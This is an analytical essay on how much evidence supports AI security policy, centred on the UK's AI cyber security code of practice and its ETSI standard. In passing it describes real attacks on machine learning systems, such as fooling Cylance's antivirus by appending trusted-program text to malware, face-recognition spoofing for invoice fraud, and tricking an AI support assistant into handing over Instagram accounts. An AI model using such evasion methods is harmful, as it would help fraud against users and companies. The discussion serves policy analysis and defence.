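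One of the commercial weaknesses was in Cylance's antivirus product, which used a list of trusted features to stop its model from flagging harmless programs. Researchers worked out what was on the list from the product, then added text from trusted programs to malicious files so that the model would classify them as safe, which it did. Raff and colleagues consider this one of the few cases where a hardened model had to be part of the solution, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. They classify it as a flaw that criminals had good reason to use but may never have used before the company dealt with it.

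The flaw was serious, but it has caused no known harm. A report on AI security should state both facts. The flaw could have caused harm that was never traced to it, since a company investigating an infection months later might never learn which weakness had let the file in.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing alternatives allow. Estimating it for an attack on a machine learning system requires comparing the harm the attack caused with the harm the same people would have done by other means. Raff and colleagues ask a related question, which is whether the attacker had to give up an easier way to reach the same goal. A criminal who wanted to change a patient's cancer diagnosis could alter a medical scan so that a model misread it, but anyone with enough access to do this could more easily edit the patient's record.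 Malware authors can likewise buy tools that hide a file from most antivirus products. In both examples, a perfect model would prevent very little harm because the attacker could use the easier method.

The Shanghai case is harder to judge. Criminals can produce fake invoices without fooling face recognition or any other model, as two other gangs did. Yicai Global's *Tax, Finance Experts Suspected as Shanghai Cracks USD830 Million Fake Invoices Case* (2022) describes a fraud in the same city that produced about 5.6 billion yuan of fake invoices, 11 times as much as the face recognition case, by abusing tax incentives. The other gang hacked into oil inventory data to generate fake purchase invoices, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking*.

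But this gang may not have been able to use other methods. The main suspects in the 5.6 billion yuan case were finance and tax professionals, and the oil fraud needed people who could tamper with business data. The face recognition gang paid 30 yuan for a stranger's photo and identity details, and charged between 25 and 300 yuan to defeat a check. Its most realistic alternative was probably to pay people to register companies in their own names. That would have cost more, and those people could have led the police to the gang.

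Suppose the gang could have issued 80% of its invoices this way. The marginal harm of the attack would then be the tax lost on the other 20%, plus the trouble caused to people who found themselves listed as owners of shell companies. The 80% is a guess, and nobody has published the evidence needed to replace it. The attack probably made an existing kind of fraud cheaper and safer rather than creating a new one. Raff and colleagues object to this case because the tax office could have avoided the problem by requiring fingerprints or registration in person, not because the gang might have had an easier alternative.

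The same comparison gives a different result for Instagram, where most of the marginal risk came from the number of accounts compromised rather than the novelty of the trick. Human support staff also fall for tricks, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security. A determined hacker might therefore have taken over a single valuable account without the AI assistant. But the attackers compromised an average of roughly 450 accounts a day for six weeks. Deceiving human staff at that rate would have taken far more work, and somebody would probably have noticed sooner.

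### Why nobody has a total

Adding up the cases above would give a meaningless number. The Shanghai figure is the value of documents, the Instagram figure is a count of people, and the first Grok figure is a gross loss, most of which was recovered. Calculating a total would also require deciding how to treat shared causes, such as the authentication codes in Changsha, and the losses that developers allege from distillation.

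The large collections of incidents don't solve this problem. Of the 6,639 labelled records that Lambros and Wilson analysed, only 342 (5%) came from a database of harms, and these include discrimination and deepfakes as well as attacks. For 16 of their 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson also had no direct measurement of the share of relevant harm reports that their method found, so they assumed it was about 1%. Under that assumption, five reports in a category would stand for about 500. Assuming 10% instead would reduce the estimate to 50.

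Disclosure is also uneven. The public knows about the 20,225 Instagram users because Meta had to notify state authorities about exposed personal data. A company that lost money without exposing anyone's data might have no such duty. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a forecast that cybercrime of all kinds could cost about $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, but they don't give a share for attacks on AI systems.

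### What a record without a catastrophe can show

Even a complete record of past losses could badly understate the risk, because a few very large losses may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose small attacks cost an industry £500,000 every year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs £200 million. The expected loss is then £2.5 million a year, of which £2 million comes from the rare attack. But there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would include no large attack, and an analyst who relied on them would estimate the yearly loss at £500,000, a fifth of the true figure.

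Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much reassurance a clean record provides. Let r be the yearly rate of catastrophes per system, and let T be the number of system-years observed, where one system-year is one system in use for one year. If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant rate, then:

Chance of seeing none = e^(−rT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 1,000 system-years:

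e^(−1,000r) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.003

Even after a thousand system-years without a catastrophe, the true rate could therefore still be about 3 in 1,000 a year. The table shows what this rate would mean if a catastrophe cost £100 million.

| System-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Expected yearly loss per system at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | £3,000,000 |
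| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | £300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | £30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | £300 |

The true rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero. Quoting £300,000 as the expected loss to argue for an expensive rule would misuse the calculation just as badly as quoting zero to argue against it. With so little data, the case for or against the rule has to rest on other evidence, such as what the system can do and how easily testers can make it misbehave.

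The calculation is also too optimistic when systems share a weakness. If 1,000 companies run agents on the same model for a year, one new attack might work against all of them, so their clean record is closer to one observation than to 1,000. A single clean year is compatible with a chance of catastrophe as high as 95% a year. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a catastrophe, which is reasonable for an emptied bank account but less so for a slow data leak. Finally, it applies only to systems like those in the record, so a thousand years of experience with agents that could only read files would provide little reassurance about agents that can make payments.

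## How can evidence-based policy be told from evidence chosen to fit a policy?

When there are few records of real attacks, officials have to rely on other evidence, and they may pick whatever supports a decision they already prefer. The best sign that they haven't done this is that a different finding would have changed their decision. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, so they have to look for indirect signs, each of which can mislead.

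### What the phrase means

Evidence-based policy follows from rigorous and accurate use of research. Policy-based evidence is evidence that someone seeks, selects or presents to support a decision they already prefer. In 2014 Anne Glover, then the European Commission's chief scientist, gave the example of an imaginary commissioner who decides over a weekend to ban credit cards and on Monday tells staff to find evidence that the cards lead to debt.

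*The politics of evidence* (Parkhurst, 2017) pairs this example with a real complaint. The criminologist Tim Hope alleged to a House of Commons committee, which reported in 2006, that the Home Office had commissioned two case studies of burglary reduction but written up only one. Hope presumed that the department chose that one because burglary had fallen further in that case.

The phrase "policy-based evidence" is easy to misuse because motives are usually hard to prove. Cairney, in *The UK government's imaginative use of evidence to make policy*, calls it a dramatic political slogan and asks for clearer criteria that allow for policymakers' need to combine evidence with values and political judgement. Strassheim and Kettunen (2014), in *When does evidence-based policy turn into policy-based evidence?*, argue that the facts used in policy emerge from a struggle over political and scientific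 authority, not from a simple sequence in which research comes first and policy follows. This is especially so, they argue, where people dispute how to validate knowledge. Attack research fits that description well, since testers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. But if all policy evidence comes out of such a struggle, the struggle can't distinguish the bad cases, so a critic has to point to something specific that an official or researcher did with the evidence.

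### Which facts people gather, and how they read them

Parkhurst distinguishes technical bias, which breaks the rules of good science, from issue bias, which leaves out some of what the public cares about. Either can arise when people create, select or interpret evidence.

The tobacco industry provides a clear case of technical bias in gathering facts. Researchers who read Philip Morris's internal documents found that the company had changed the protocols for its studies of cigarette additives after early results showed harm. They also concluded that it had designed studies too small to produce many significant findings. Someone testing an AI system could likewise slant the result in either direction, without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak or a strong attacker.

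Relevant facts can also be missing when every study is sound. An evaluation of InSite, a clinic in Vancouver where people could inject drugs under supervision, found less needle sharing and fewer discarded needles. According to Parkhurst, the evaluation did not measure the effect on drug crime or compare the clinic's cost-effectiveness with that of prosecuting dealers, the policy Canada's prime minister preferred. Similarly, a study of attack success rates does not measure the burden a defence would place on the people who have to use the system.

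People can also misread properly gathered facts. Many experts credited Senegal's low HIV rate to an early and inclusive government response. In 2010 about 0.7% of Senegalese adults had HIV, compared with 13% in Zambia, so the response appeared to have worked. But neighbouring Mauritania had a rate of 0.8% without any comparable response. An analyst can misjudge the marginal risk of an attack in the same way, by comparing it with the wrong alternative.

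Readers can also misread percentages. An 18% increase in a 10% risk raises it only to 11.8%, but a hurried reader may think the chance of harm is 18%. Such errors are often innocent, so they don't show that anyone was defending a policy.

### Which mistake is worse?

Two officials can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a rule because they differ over which mistake would be worse. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

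Let p be the probability that an attack risk is serious, M the loss from failing to act on a serious risk, and F the cost of acting on a risk that turns out to be minor. Acting is better on average if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

A cautious official who thinks that missing a serious risk is nine times as bad as imposing a needless rule should act if the probability that the risk is serious is above 10%. A neutral official, who considers the two mistakes equally bad, should act only above 50%. If both estimate the probability at 30%, the cautious official will act and the neutral one will wait, though neither has distorted the evidence.

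Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that values may help to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, which Douglas calls an indirect role, but may not replace evidence, which would be wishful thinking. For example, an official may say that a 30% chance of a medical records leak is enough to justify a rule because the leak would be disastrous. It would be a mistake to raise the estimate to 80% for that reason, even if this led to the same rule.

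Researchers also make judgements of this kind before they reach a conclusion. Douglas describes toxicologists who examined slides of liver tissue from rats dosed with dioxin, a pollutant. In three evaluations over 12 years, experts classified some of the slides differently. Repeating the study with a better method would have cost millions of dollars, so they had to decide how sure to be before calling a change malignant. People who score attacks on language models face a similar problem with ambiguous answers. The jailbreak experiment described earlier showed that the choice of judge can more than double the success rate. A tester who worries most about missing a real attack can honestly count the doubtful answers as successes, but should tell readers so.

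Some critics of the argument from inductive risk reply that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that this probability is correct. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object that the argument from inductive risk shows only that science is fallible. In their view, bringing in social values would make scientific conclusions less well justified, because people have no shared way to settle disagreements about such values.

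This objection applies more strongly to scientists than to regulators, who must either act or wait and so have to weigh the risk of acting needlessly against the risk of waiting too long. It does support publishing the estimate and its uncertainty separately from the threshold for action, so that officials with different values can use the same research.

### Why a foregone finding carries little weight

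Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an attack risk is serious and commissions a review. The reviewers know which answer the ministry wants. They would report a serious risk with a probability of 95% if the risk is serious and 90% if it is not. If they report a serious risk, the new estimate is:

0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

The review has barely changed the estimate, because the reviewers would probably have reported the same thing anyway. If the review were open, with the two probabilities at 80% and 20%, the same report would raise the estimate to about 63%.

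| Review | Chance of reporting "serious" if the risk is serious | Chance of reporting "serious" if it is not | Estimate after a "serious" report | Estimate after a "not serious" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foregone | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Open | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

The foregone review is less likely than the open review to miss a serious risk, but it is nearly useless because it so often reports one when there is none. Even if such reviews were independent, it would take 26 of them, all reporting a serious risk, to raise the estimate as far as one open review does.

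The foregone review also can't change what either official does. Whether it leaves the estimate at 31% or 18%, the cautious official acts and the neutral official waits. An open review could change either decision. Both officials would act on a report of serious risk, and both would wait after the opposite report, which would leave the estimate at 9.7%, just below the cautious official's threshold.

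A finding that goes against the reviewers' bias is stronger evidence than one that fits it. If the review with a foregone conclusion reports no serious risk, the estimate falls from 30% to 18%, whereas the expected finding raises it only to 31%. Similarly, the low count in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub census is more persuasive because they work for a security vendor.

Selective publication can weaken evidence even when every review is open. Suppose a ministry commissions five independent open reviews, each with an 80% chance of being right about whether a risk is serious. It publishes only one, choosing one that reports a serious risk if any does. If the risk is not serious, there is a 67% chance that at least one review will say it is. A reader who initially put the chance of a serious risk at 30%, and who didn't know about the other reviews, would raise that estimate to 63% after seeing a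 published report of serious risk. The correct figure is about 39%, once the ministry's selection is taken into account.

Nobody knows these probabilities in a real case, but they suggest looking for any sign that the finding would have been the same whatever the facts were. Four questions can help.

### Did the decision come before the study?

A study that appears after a decision can't have been the reason for it. To apply this test to a rule on AI security, such as the British government's code of practice, a reader can compare the date of each cited study with the date the government committed to the rule.

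A government's early commitment to a policy does not necessarily corrupt the research that follows. For *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, Vaganay (2014) collected data on more than 230 pilots and experiments that four British government departments commissioned between 1997 and 2010. A pilot is a trial of a policy, usually in a few places, before the government introduces it everywhere. Pilots were significantly shorter when the government had already committed to the reform, which may have left less time for slow effects to appear. But prior commitment had no significant effect on where the pilots took place or on how fully the final reports covered the results.

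This is better than a cynic would expect. Vaganay quotes Eric Pickles, a government minister, who told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that "you can probably get an academic to do anything you want". The finding on reporting is the weakest, however, because it rests on a close reading of only six evaluations. Vaganay also says that the poor quality of evaluation reports severely hindered the project. The data cover only publicly known commitments, so they would not include a minister who had decided privately.

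The main objection to this test is that a decision can be right even if the evidence for it came later. If a company learns that strangers can make its agent transfer money, it should restrict payments at once and measure the danger afterwards. A government may also have to act before anyone can finish a study. In such cases, officials should present the later study as a check on the decision and be willing to reverse the decision. Presenting the study as the original reason would be misleading, even if its findings are correct.

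### Could a contrary finding have changed the decision?

The most direct of the four tests is whether new evidence changes a position. Douglas proposes a similar test for scientists, whose reasoning is often hidden from others and sometimes from themselves. If values are playing only their proper role, new evidence that reduces uncertainty should shift a scientist's claims. A scientist whose claims never shift either holds extreme views about which mistake is worse or is using values in place of evidence. Douglas considers both good reasons not to rely on that scientist.

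The test works best if officials write down in advance which result would change their minds. Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), shows why the timing matters. The trial appeared to find that the drug helped young people, but a 2015 re-analysis found no significant improvement over a placebo on any of the outcomes the trial had originally set out to measure. Critics accused the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, of looking for new outcomes during the trial until some gave a significant result. Parkhurst notes that the company has not admitted liability. A government that announces its measure of success only after seeing the results invites the same suspicion.

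However, a person may ignore a finding for a good reason. Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, said in 2006 that he opposed supervised injection sites in principle but would wait for evidence on InSite, one such clinic. The evaluation was favourable, but Harper was still disappointed when the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the clinic should stay open. He seems to fail the test, but the evaluation had not measured the effects on drug crime that concerned him, so it did not clearly contradict his view. A fairer test would have required agreement beforehand on what to measure.

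Some decisions also rest on principle. A legislator who thinks police should never use face recognition in public does not need attack statistics, and no statistic would change that position. The legislator is choosing evidence to fit a policy only if they cite the statistics as their reason.

### Did both sides face the same evidentiary standard?

People often examine unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. Parkhurst describes how opponents accused climate sceptics of choosing short periods that showed no warming, while a sceptical organisation accused the other side of choosing start years that exaggerated it. Since both sides made nearly the same accusation, an accusation of cherry-picking proves little by itself. A reader has to check the trend across all the years, and the Institute of Climate Studies says that the full record since 1970 shows a very clear rise.

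One way to tell is to ask whether an official would have accepted the same study if it had reported the opposite. A regulator might treat one laboratory demonstration as proof that an attack on an AI system is dangerous, but require years of field data to show that a defence works. A company might do the reverse, dismissing a demonstrated attack as unrealistic while advertising a defence based on its own laboratory tests.

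People may also demand evidence for a proposed change but not for existing practice. For much of the late twentieth century, doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly to prevent choking. A 2005 review found that the risk of sudden infant death was nearly three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts. It estimated that a rigorous review in the 1970s might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK. A decision to keep the current rules on AI security likewise needs evidence about its consequences.

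The objection to this test follows from inductive risk. If one mistake is much worse than the other, the two sides shouldn't face the same standard. For example, it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence that a medical device is safe from tampering than that it is vulnerable. Unequal standards are therefore suspicious mainly when nobody has explained them, or when the explanation changes with the result. AI policy researchers disagree about how high the standard should be for AI regulation in general, notably Casper and colleagues on one side and Bommasani and colleagues on the other.

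### Who gains from a high or low estimate?

Financial interests affect published findings. In an analysis of drug trials from one rheumatology conference, every industry-funded trial reported a positive result, and wider reviews have found that industry sponsorship makes positive findings more likely. This may be partly because companies choose to fund trials of drugs they expect to work, but the researchers who analysed the conference trials concluded that the trials' design also favoured the sponsors. Vaganay found that this kind of bias appeared more limited in British government pilots.

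Almost everyone who can measure attacks on AI systems has some interest in the answer, and many have interests on both sides.

| Group | Possible gain from a high estimate | Possible gain from a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Publications and grants for work on attacks | Publications for a defence that appears to work |
| Security vendors | More demand for protection | Evidence that their own product works |
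| AI developers | Support for action against rivals who copy their models | Customers' trust and lighter regulation |
| Government agencies | Larger budgets and wider powers | Less criticism of AI systems that they use or promote |
| Companies that use AI | An excuse when a system fails | Fewer questions from customers and insurers |

These incentives don't show that any particular estimate is wrong. The people with the most to gain are often the only ones with the data, so ignoring them would mean, for example, ignoring most of what anyone knows about distillation. It makes more sense to ask them for data and methods that others can check. Their interest should also be less of a reason to doubt a finding that goes against it.

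A list of interested parties should include the people a system is used on. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue that defences against attacks can serve those who already hold power. Their main example is face recognition. A defence that defeats masks works against protesters as well as bank robbers, because the system can't distinguish between them. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning safe and impossible to deceive. Albert and colleagues object that DARPA never specified whom the systems should be safe from.

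Several kinds of attack can have legitimate uses. Someone who suspects that a company used their photograph to train a face recognition model could use a privacy attack to find out, and might then be able to sue. A photographer could slightly alter pictures of a demonstration so that software can't identify the people in them. Researchers might extract information from a lender's model to learn whether it takes race or gender into account. Defenses against these attacks would also make the models harder to investigate.

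Albert and colleagues also describe an invented contest between a surveillance state and protesters. The protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters then try specially patterned clothing and glasses, until the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The state sees each defence as a security improvement, but the protesters end up under more intrusive surveillance. The individual techniques exist, but the sequence is speculative, and the paper doesn't measure how often stronger defences have harmed protesters or researchers.

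The same defences can also protect ordinary people. Better checks on face images might have stopped the account thefts in Nanjing. Cairney (2016), in *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making*, distinguishes uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, where people understand the problem in different ways. A more accurate count of successful attacks would reduce uncertainty about face recognition, but people could still disagree about whether a protester avoiding identification should count as a security failure.

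Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors examine their customers' human rights records and refuse to harden systems where the likely attackers are people defending their rights. They concede that similar voluntary measures have struggled to stop abuses in the spyware industry. A regulator could take the more modest step of requiring anyone who estimates attack risk to state who the expected attackers are and whose losses the estimate includes. An estimate for a bank's identity check could then include losses to the customers it protects, while an estimate for police cameras would also have to include losses to the people a stronger system would expose.

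## What evidence stood behind government rules on AI security?

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which became the basis of a European standard within a year. The research behind the code shows that attacks on AI systems are feasible and that many businesses had made no special preparations for them. That research includes very little about how often attacks happen or what they cost. The government acknowledged part of this weakness and treated it as a reason not to make the code binding. The European Union has made some protection against attacks compulsory, while US agencies have mostly published guidance and run tests.

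Proposals for such rules predate the code. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter proposed "AI security compliance" programmes modelled on the rules that protect payment cards. Regulators would have organisations consider the risk of attack before adopting an AI system, make attacks harder and plan a response. A year earlier, in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar and three colleagues had asked researchers for transparent benchmarks of attacks and defences, and for systems designed to help investigators after an attack. Without benchmarks and systems like these, a regulator would struggle to tell whether compliance rules worked.

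### From guidelines to a draft code

The British code grew out of security guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with its US counterpart and other agencies. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned them into a draft code with 12 principles, which it put out for comment in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Under the draft, organisations would train their staff, model the threats to their systems, give an AI system only the permissions it needs, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

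DSIT published several pieces of commissioned research alongside the draft. The table shows the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The guidelines appear, and DSIT commissions a business survey |
| January–February 2024 | Interviewers carry out the survey |
| February 2024 | A review of security recommendations is finished, and the risk assessment stops collecting literature |
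| May 2024 | DSIT publishes the draft code and the research |
| August 2024 | The consultation closes |
| January 2025 | The government publishes the final code |
| April 2025 | The standards body ETSI publishes a technical specification |
| December 2025 | ETSI adopts a European standard |

DSIT wrote that a "comprehensive evidence base" had determined its approach, but an annex to the same document more accurately calls the research an "initial evidence base" in a field that is "still nascent".

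### The case studies in the risk assessment

The consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote the main study, DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They reviewed academic papers and government and industry reports, and mapped weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to maintenance. For each weakness, they described how somebody could exploit it and what might follow. They did not set out to estimate how often such exploitation happens.

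The closest it comes to evidence of real attacks is a collection of case studies. The summary gives their number as 23, but the table contains 22, as does the count in the call for views. Researchers, security testers or others demonstrating a weakness carried out the attacks in 17 of the 22. These 17 cases include the Proofpoint and Cylance tests described earlier, and exercises in which Microsoft's staff attacked its own systems.

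That leaves five cases with a hostile or unknown attacker, and two are weak evidence of harm from attacks on machine learning. In one, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and stole data from computers that installed it. This was an attack on ordinary software distribution. In the other, an unknown person flooded a malware-sharing service with altered samples of one family of ransomware, but the study reports no resulting loss. The third case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

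The remaining two cases involved large frauds. In the wig fraud against ID.me described earlier, the study says California paid out at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The man wore the same wig in the photograph on each forged licence and in the selfie that ID.me compared with it. The two faces did match, so the more serious failure was probably that ID.me accepted forged licences. The last case, the Shanghai tax fraud, is the largest reported loss in the government's evidence. The study says it led to the "fraudulent acquisition of $77 million", but as explained earlier, that figure is the face value of fake invoices, not the money anyone lost or gained.

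DSIT conceded that "only a few incidents were real-life examples" and added that the assessment had "clearly highlighted" the substantial effect that weaknesses can have on users' safety. The demonstrations show that some effects are possible, but in most of the cases nobody had suffered them.

The risk assessment is more open about this problem than the policy document, acknowledging that the scarcity of real cases may have limited its ability to draw conclusions beyond theory. Its writers tried to compensate by interviewing Grant Thornton's clients about their practical experience. They invited 17 organisations and held seven interviews, five with clients and two with outside experts. Only one of the organisations had deployed its own AI system, beyond standard products such as Microsoft's Copilot. The interviews could show how companies were thinking about AI security but could hardly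 make up for missing records of attacks.

### Did the survey ask about attacks?

DSIT also paid the market research company IFF Research to survey businesses that used AI or planned to. According to IFF Research (2025), DSIT commissioned the survey in November 2023, the month the guidelines appeared. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) reports the results of 350 telephone interviews. Its best-known finding is that 47% of the businesses surveyed had no security practices specifically for AI.

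The 47% figure covers only the 239 businesses already using AI. In the call for views, DSIT described the sample of 350 and then attributed the figure to "respondents", so it is easy to misread as a share of all 350. Among the 111 businesses that only planned to use AI, 25% expected to have no such practices. Combining the two groups gives about 40%.

Stedman, describing the project on IFF Research's website, makes a bigger mistake, writing that 14% of businesses had not considered cybersecurity for AI. The survey's 14% is a share of only the businesses that had no AI-specific practices or didn't expect to have any, and it includes those that said they knew too little about the subject. The businesses in that 14% made up about 6% of the full sample.

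A business without AI-specific security practices may still be secure. ChatGPT was the most common AI product in the survey, and some businesses said that they did not use AI for anything sensitive or that their general security already covered it. Nine in ten businesses had at least one general arrangement for managing cyber risk, such as a formal policy. But businesses that claimed to have AI-specific practices were not necessarily protected, since 29% of those that had or planned them could not say what they were.

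The sample was not representative, because DSIT deliberately included many medium and large businesses and did not weight the results to correct for this. This probably made businesses look better prepared than they were, since only 31% of AI users with fewer than ten employees had AI-specific practices, compared with 40% of all AI users in the survey. The 3% response rate is less of a problem than it seems, because interviewers couldn't reach most of the businesses they called and many of the others did not use AI. The survey is still reasonable evidence that many businesses had given AI security little thought.

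DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024) provides almost no evidence about attacks. Its only question about breaches asked whether the organisation had found a vulnerability, or suffered a breach, because of the AI service it was using. Interviewers put this question only to the about 35 businesses that had paid somebody else to develop their AI. This excluded businesses that bought ready-made products, the most common way to adopt AI, unless they had also outsourced some development.

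Of the businesses asked, 81% said no, 11% had found a vulnerability and 4% had experienced a breach. The percentages fit a total of 27 answers, so the 4% was a single business, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 19%. That breach might not have been an attack on a model, because a business could also have reported a stolen password for an AI service.

DSIT left this result out of the survey findings in its call for views. That was defensible because so few businesses answered, but asking all 239 AI users would have added only a few seconds to each interview. If none of them had reported a breach, the upper limit on the share that knew of one would have been about 1.3%, assuming a random sample. That figure would not have covered attacks that businesses had not noticed.

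### Remedies that few people had tested

DSIT commissioned a review of possible ways to reduce AI security risks from Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University and chief executive of Mindgard, which sells AI security. In *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, Garraghan (2024) found 67 publications that together made 45 different recommendations, such as cleaning training data, limiting queries and training staff.

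Garraghan also collected 23 reported incidents and demonstrations involving AI in actual use. Fewer than 30% were real incidents. Only 7% of the reports examined whether ways of detecting or fixing the problem worked. Another 26% relied on academic work with similar models for evidence, 27% offered a remedy without supporting evidence, and 40% offered no remedy.

Some recommendations had known problems. Four of the publications in the review recommend distillation, a defence in which developers train a small model to copy a larger one so that small changes to an input have less effect. Garraghan notes that researchers have found weaknesses in it. For attacks that copy a model, two of the frameworks recommend at least 16 general measures on governance and data. Garraghan found it unclear how some of these would help, since a model still has to give its users meaningful answers.

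Agreement between the publications was also weaker evidence than it looked. Garraghan found that the main frameworks, including those from NIST, MITRE, OWASP, Google and the National Cyber Security Centre, overlapped heavily and sometimes cited one another. DSIT nevertheless used the "overlapping requirements highlighted by industry and governments" to argue that people saw security requirements as essential. This may describe opinion fairly, but if four organisations copy a measure that a fifth proposed, their agreement adds no new evidence that the measure works.

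DSIT quoted Garraghan's conclusion that the reported risks strongly justified new recommendations. It published the full review, but its summary did not mention how few remedies anyone had tested. Garraghan had also written that many of the recommendations were conventional security practices. This weakens the argument for AI-specific rules, but it makes the untested measures less worrying, because access controls and software inventories also help against ordinary attacks.

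### What the consultation showed

DSIT received 123 responses to its proposals, about two thirds of them from organisations. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 116 respondents answered the main question, whether they agreed with a voluntary code that would feed into a global standard. Of these, 80% said yes, 11% said no and 9% didn't know.

The 80% figure measures support among people who chose to respond and is not evidence of how dangerous attacks are. The question also combined the code and the standard, so respondents who wanted only one had no simple way to answer. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately.

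DSIT used the responses to improve the text. It added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models, replaced the term "data controller" because it has a different meaning in data protection law, and commissioned a guide to putting the code into practice. But it misdescribed one result. When DSIT asked whether the draft contained enough detail, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. In the government response, DSIT called the 45% "a majority" and cited support for the current level of detail as one reason for not adding more to the code.

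### Was the evidence chosen to fit the code?

Much of the code's content predates the research, since DSIT took it from the 2023 guidelines. The government had also produced codes for internet-connected devices and app stores, so it was always likely to propose one for AI. But DSIT announced the draft only after the main studies were complete, and it considered several other options, including a certification scheme and an awareness campaign. The public record does not show when officials privately settled on a code.

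It is hard to think of a survey result that would have stopped the code. Even if most businesses had already had AI-specific practices, DSIT could have argued that they needed a common standard. DSIT did not say in advance what evidence would make it drop the plan, and it went ahead despite the small number of real incidents. The evidence did affect how far the government went and what the code covered. DSIT decided against consulting on regulation at that stage, partly because it needed to understand the evidence "more fully". It also considered guidance on a single stage of development, but rejected this because the risk assessment had found risks at every stage.

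DSIT was open about demanding more evidence for regulation than for a voluntary code, which is reasonable. It was less even-handed in comparing the code with other voluntary measures. It rejected a guide that developers would complete for their customers, partly because the guide would burden organisations and would not necessarily improve security as much as a code. But DSIT was still asking businesses what the code would cost them, and its review had found little evidence about which measures worked. Its claim that baseline requirements "will help reduce the number of cyber attacks" was a plausible prediction that the research had not tested.

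Several of those involved could gain from the code. Mindgard sells AI security, and Garraghan's review predicted greater use of such products. The number of AI security providers identified in the UK later rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 study, according to DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*. This doesn't show that the code caused the growth, or that Garraghan's commercial interest distorted the review. That interest makes the review's least convenient findings for a security company, such as the small number of real incidents, more credible. AI developers may also have supported a voluntary code because they preferred it to a binding one.

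There is little sign that DSIT invented or suppressed evidence. It published the full studies, including their limitations and the questionnaire. Its main fault was overstating how much they showed. The studies support the claims that AI systems have distinctive weaknesses and that many businesses were unprepared, but they were not "comprehensive", because they barely covered whether anyone had been attacked.

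### Does a voluntary code need less proof?

The best defence of the government is that a cheap, voluntary code needs less evidence than a law. Let p be the chance that the risk is serious, L the loss it would then cause, e the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C the measure's cost, which companies pay whether or not the risk is serious. The measure is worth adopting if:

p × e × L > C, which means p > C ÷ (e × L)

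The table uses invented figures and assumes that a serious risk would cause a loss of £100 million.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Chance of serious risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | £20 million | 50% | above 40% |
| Voluntary code | £1 million | 5% | above 20% |
| Voluntary code that few companies follow | £1 million | 1% | never worthwhile |

An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is serious should adopt the code and wait for more evidence before introducing the rule. This is roughly what DSIT did. However, the last row shows that even a low-cost code may not be worth adopting if its measures don't work or companies ignore it. The weakest part of the British case was therefore the evidence about remedies, more than the lack of incidents. DSIT said it planned to monitor how many organisations adopted the code and whether it worked, which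 is the right kind of evidence to collect.

This defence also applies only while the code remains voluntary. The British government's 2018 code for internet-connected consumer devices was voluntary too, and it later formed the basis for compulsory requirements in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. That may have been a good decision, but a government that did the same with AI would need stronger evidence for the law than it had needed for the voluntary code.

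### How the code became a European standard

DSIT planned from the start to submit the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies, universities and governments. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the full standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow the standard. In DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the government promised to update the British code to match it.

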